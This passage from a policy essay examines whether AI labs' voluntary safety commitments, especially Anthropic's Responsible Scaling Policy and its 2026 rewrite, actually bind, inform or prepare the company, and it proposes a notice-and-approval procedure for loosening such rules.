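| It prepares | A future requirement gets people to build safeguards and tests early | Work starts sooner than it otherwise would have |
| It informs | Outsiders can compare the plan with what the lab does, and object | The lab changes course after an objection, or avoids a step it would have to explain |
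| It persuades | Other labs copy the plan, or governments turn it into law | Others adopt similar rules that they would not have adopted anyway |

There is little evidence that plans bind. Anthropic's ten-day hold in 2025 and OpenAI's partial halt on Astra come closest, and both were short.

There is more evidence that plans inform people. After readers found the research threshold in version 3.0 ambiguous, Anthropic clarified it in less than six weeks, though it chose the laxer reading. Publishing also affects staff. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues often told people who wanted to loosen a safeguard that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

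A lab can be open about its work without being well prepared. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades between B− and B+ for sharing information. For existential safety, which covers readiness for extreme risks from future AI, none got higher than a D+.

The evidence that one company's safety policy persuades others to follow is mixed. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and notes that some companies have since built similar classifiers against biological weapons. But Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea at the time, and governments were asking for safety commitments, so some of this would probably have happened anyway. Williams and Freund feared the opposite effect, that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an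 excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic's example can't explain every retreat, since OpenAI had loosened its framework ten months before the rewrite.

### What a deadline hurried at Anthropic

The best evidence is for preparation, and most of it comes from Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. He believes the company's models would have been easier to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons without a policy very like this one. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

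Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers should be exempt, and get partner companies that offer Claude to run the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, and did not all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, only some of them would have taken the work seriously, and the models would have remained easy to jailbreak.

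The policy also sped up security work. Anthropic expanded its security capacity and worked especially on limiting how fast data can leave its network, which slows down anyone trying to steal files as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky is less sure that this was the best use of people's time, because he worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

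Karnofsky led the move to softer goals, so he has an interest in showing that a plan can work without rigid promises. But he volunteers these doubts, and also says he isn't sure the jailbreak work deserved so much effort. Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it first used them, which supports his account that the work started early.

The policy did much less to prepare Anthropic for ASL-4 than for ASL-3, because protection against state-backed hackers seemed unachievable. Staff could either bet on projects that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the requirement came late. In Karnofsky's account, the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared, even though the policy still called for a pause if the safeguards were not ready. He concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and suggests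 that a runner will finish faster trying to beat a personal record than trying to beat the world record.

Karnofsky's account is also relevant to the footnote about insiders. Some people thought ASL-3 security meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access could not steal the weights. He considered that standard unrealistic in the time available, which makes it more likely that Anthropic could not have met it when it narrowed the requirement.

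### Would the work get done without the threat?

Anthropic hurried its ASL-3 work while it still had a rule against releasing models without adequate safeguards. Critics can therefore say that the rule made Anthropic hurry, and that this benefit will be lost without it. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, worries that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions now that it no longer has to stop if they are missing.

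Karnofsky replies that the old policy never made staff put safety goals above everything else. He thinks it influenced them mostly because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Missing a goal can still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He admits that this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models.

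An example with invented numbers shows what each side gets right. A manager is deciding whether to lend engineers to a safety project, which would cost $1 million. If the safeguards are late, the rule requires the company to hold back a model, which would lose it $50 million. The manager thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the company would follow the rule, and expects the engineers to raise the chance of finishing on time by 50 percentage points. The expected benefit of lending them is 0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $5 million, which exceeds the $1 million cost, so the manager lends them.

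If everyone expects the company to rewrite the rule when the time comes, the chance of enforcement might fall to one in a hundred. Lending the engineers is then worth only $250,000, so they stay where they are, which is the critics' point. Lending them is worth even less, $100,000, if the chance of enforcement stays at one in five but the goal is so hard that the engineers improve the odds of meeting it by just one percentage point. Karnofsky describes roughly this situation with ASL-4.

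A missed goal might have a 90 percent chance of leading to embarrassment and bad reviews that cost the lab $3 million. If the goal is achievable, lending the engineers is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × $3 million, or $1.35 million, in avoided losses. That justifies a $1 million project but not a $4 million one, which the threat of holding back a model would have justified. Softer goals should therefore be enough to motivate cheap safety work, but not expensive work.

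Anthropic's Roadmap is the closest thing to a test of this question. By its own judgement, the company has met most of the Roadmap's dated goals, even though it had no duty to pause if it missed them. While building a prototype that checks which weights produced an output, Anthropic began cryptographically signing its internal model traffic, and the signing has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

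This success is weaker evidence than it looks. When Anthropic chose the goals, it asked the people who would do the work whether it was feasible, so a high success rate was likely. None of the goals required the company to hold back a finished model. When it had done less testing of its alignment arguments than it intended, it retired the goal.

The new policy requires outside review of some Risk Reports, and this binding duty seems to have led the company to prepare early. Karnofsky explained that committing to future reviews puts pressure on the company to gain experience beforehand, and lets potential reviewers expect demand for their work. METR then reviewed part of the August report before the duty applied.

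### What Anthropic's employees told people

The argument that commitment matters depends partly on what outsiders believed Anthropic had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". He says some also told him the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not.

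These were mostly private conversations, but thezvi reprints one public exchange. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since explained that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. His words can be read that way, but then they were a poor answer to the critic, who wanted to know what the company would do.

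Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks Habryka chose a bad example but accepts the broader complaint. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, the policy's text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those at fault.

People had especially good reason to rely on the first version of Anthropic's policy. According to Williams and Freund, its exception for competitors covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic extended the exception to any rival that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So someone who joined the company in early 2024 because of the policy was relying on a much firmer promise than the one Anthropic dropped in 2026.

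### Who loses when a lab withdraws a promise?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. He thought it plausible that the commitments had also helped the company raise money from investors who cared about safety, but he could not confirm this.

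The harm differs from group to group. Employees can resign, but they can't get back the years they spent helping the company succeed. Investors and donors may be unable to recover money Anthropic has already spent. A rival that slowed down because it expected Anthropic to do the same would have fallen behind for nothing, though no lab is known to have done this.

Policymakers could suffer the most lasting harm, because a chance to pass a law may not return. If a legislator drops a bill because the leading labs have promised to restrain themselves, and the labs later withdraw that promise, the public is left with neither. Thomas replied that the policy was meant to make such rules easier to write into law by showing that they could work. He asked Ó hÉigeartaigh to explain how it had made regulation less likely. Nobody in the exchange named a bill that failed because of the policy, and California,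 New York and the European Union later required frameworks. This harm is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

The damage to trust from broken commitments is easier to see. When Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word, and Mowshowitz proposed "intending" instead. If outsiders discount everything a lab promises, it can't reassure them with a promise even when it is sincere. That could make it harder for labs to reach an agreement with each other, since each would need to believe the others.

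Habryka still thought Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he considered "obviously unworkable" and thought the company should never have published. But he argued that a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still answer for having made it. Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what conditions would be like by 2026 and was looking for the firm commitments that would achieve the most. Habryka replied that a company can't find those by making "firm" commitments and seeing which ones it wants to keep.

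Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is wrong. He wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat it as sacred. He also worries about making companies afraid to admit mistakes.

Mowshowitz thinks this overlooks what made the commitments work. Anthropic could always change the policy, and no court would stop it, so the main penalty for breaking a commitment was that people would be angry. If people agree not to be angry, little penalty remains. He has a point, but anger is a crude penalty because a lab that never promises much escapes it. One reader of his post was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than OpenAI, which the reader accused of laughing at the idea of safety.

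### How to change a bad promise

Karnofsky's strongest argument is that a lab writing rules for technology that doesn't exist yet will get some of them wrong. A rigid rule can then oblige it to do something useless or harmful. He gives several ways this can happen:

- The rule can take safety staff away from more important work, since they often have to carry it out.
- People who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose.
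- A rule that is very expensive and does little good can turn the rest of the company against safety work in general.

He also thinks that he and METR made such an error in 2023, when they imagined a single line at which a model would become clearly dangerous. They overlooked a grey zone, which for biological weapons had already lasted more than nine months by February 2026. A rule that required a pause throughout it could have stopped the company for a long time.

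This shows that a lab needs a way to change its rules. It does not follow that the lab should be able to change them by itself, without warning, when one of its products is about to break them. Courts, clubs and companies all have procedures for amending their rules that are harder to use than an ordinary decision. For a safety plan, the procedure could have three parts:

- *Notice.* The lab publishes any loosening 60 days before it takes effect, and the old text governs any model it releases in the meantime.
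- *Reasons.* It explains what it has learned since it wrote the rule, and which current or planned models the change would affect.
- *Outside approval.* People with no financial interest in the next release have to agree.

Stricter rules could take effect at once, because nobody needs protection from a lab that wants to be more careful.

Anthropic narrowed the footnote about insiders on 14 May 2025 and released Opus 4 on 22 May. If it had been required to give 60 days' notice, the new wording would have taken effect on 13 July. To release Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to show that it met the old standard, wait seven more weeks, or persuade the outside body that an exception was safe. Its argument for the change might have been good enough, but someone outside the company would have tested it before the release, and would have known if Anthropic's security fell short of the old wording.

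Anthropic could have published a draft of the February 2026 rewrite two months before the new policy took effect without delaying it. Thomas wrote that staff had been able to see something very similar for at least three months, and that an early discussion was widely accessible inside the company in January 2025.

Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, since this change took a year of hard work. He wants changing the policy to remain somewhat difficult, but less difficult than that. However, that work happened inside the company, where outsiders couldn't see the arguments or prepare for the result. Public notice of proposed changes could protect outsiders better and take far less staff time.

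Anthropic's amendment rule has parts of such a procedure, but it only requires the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Giving the trust a veto over any loosening of the plan would take only a small legal change, though it would greatly alter who decides. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is independent enough, given its membership and the company's past behaviour. Outsiders who understand the subject are also hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety field and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's work.

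An amendment procedure can also be too slow. If a rule turned out to make a model more dangerous, 60 days would be too long to wait to change it. An emergency clause could let the lab act at once if it announced the change and sought approval within, say, a week. The lab could misuse this clause, but the announcement would let the public see what it had done. The lab could also get around the amendment procedure by changing it first, unless that required the same notice and approval as changing the rest of the plan.

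Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that would be relatively easy for Anthropic to make. It could promise a minimum staff or budget for its Roadmap goals, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would force it to stop development while its rivals continued. A minimum budget would also make soft goals more credible, because people could see whether the company was funding the work.

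### A commitment without a process, and a process without a commitment

OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge had almost no process behind it. The company set no yearly schedule and published no accounts, so its safety team could not force it to provide the computing power. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had an elaborate process but no general duty to pause. It has met most of its goals and delayed some work, but it alone decides when to drop a goal or end a delay.

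These cases suggest that making a plan matters more for work that a lab can finish without giving up too much. Such work mostly needs a person responsible for it, a deadline, and colleagues who know it matters. OpenAI's researchers got little from a number announced without these things. Commitment matters more when following the plan means stopping, because the people who made the plan then have the strongest reasons to change it. In February 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete that voluntary governance works only for a time, and that competition takes over as AI gets close to human level.

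A lab that isn't willing to promise a pause can still promise not to loosen its rules without notice and outside approval. This promise is easier to keep because it doesn't require the lab to know in advance which dangers will matter or what its rivals will do. Keeping it would hurt the lab most when a finished model failed to meet the rules, which is also when outsiders would most need the lab to keep it.
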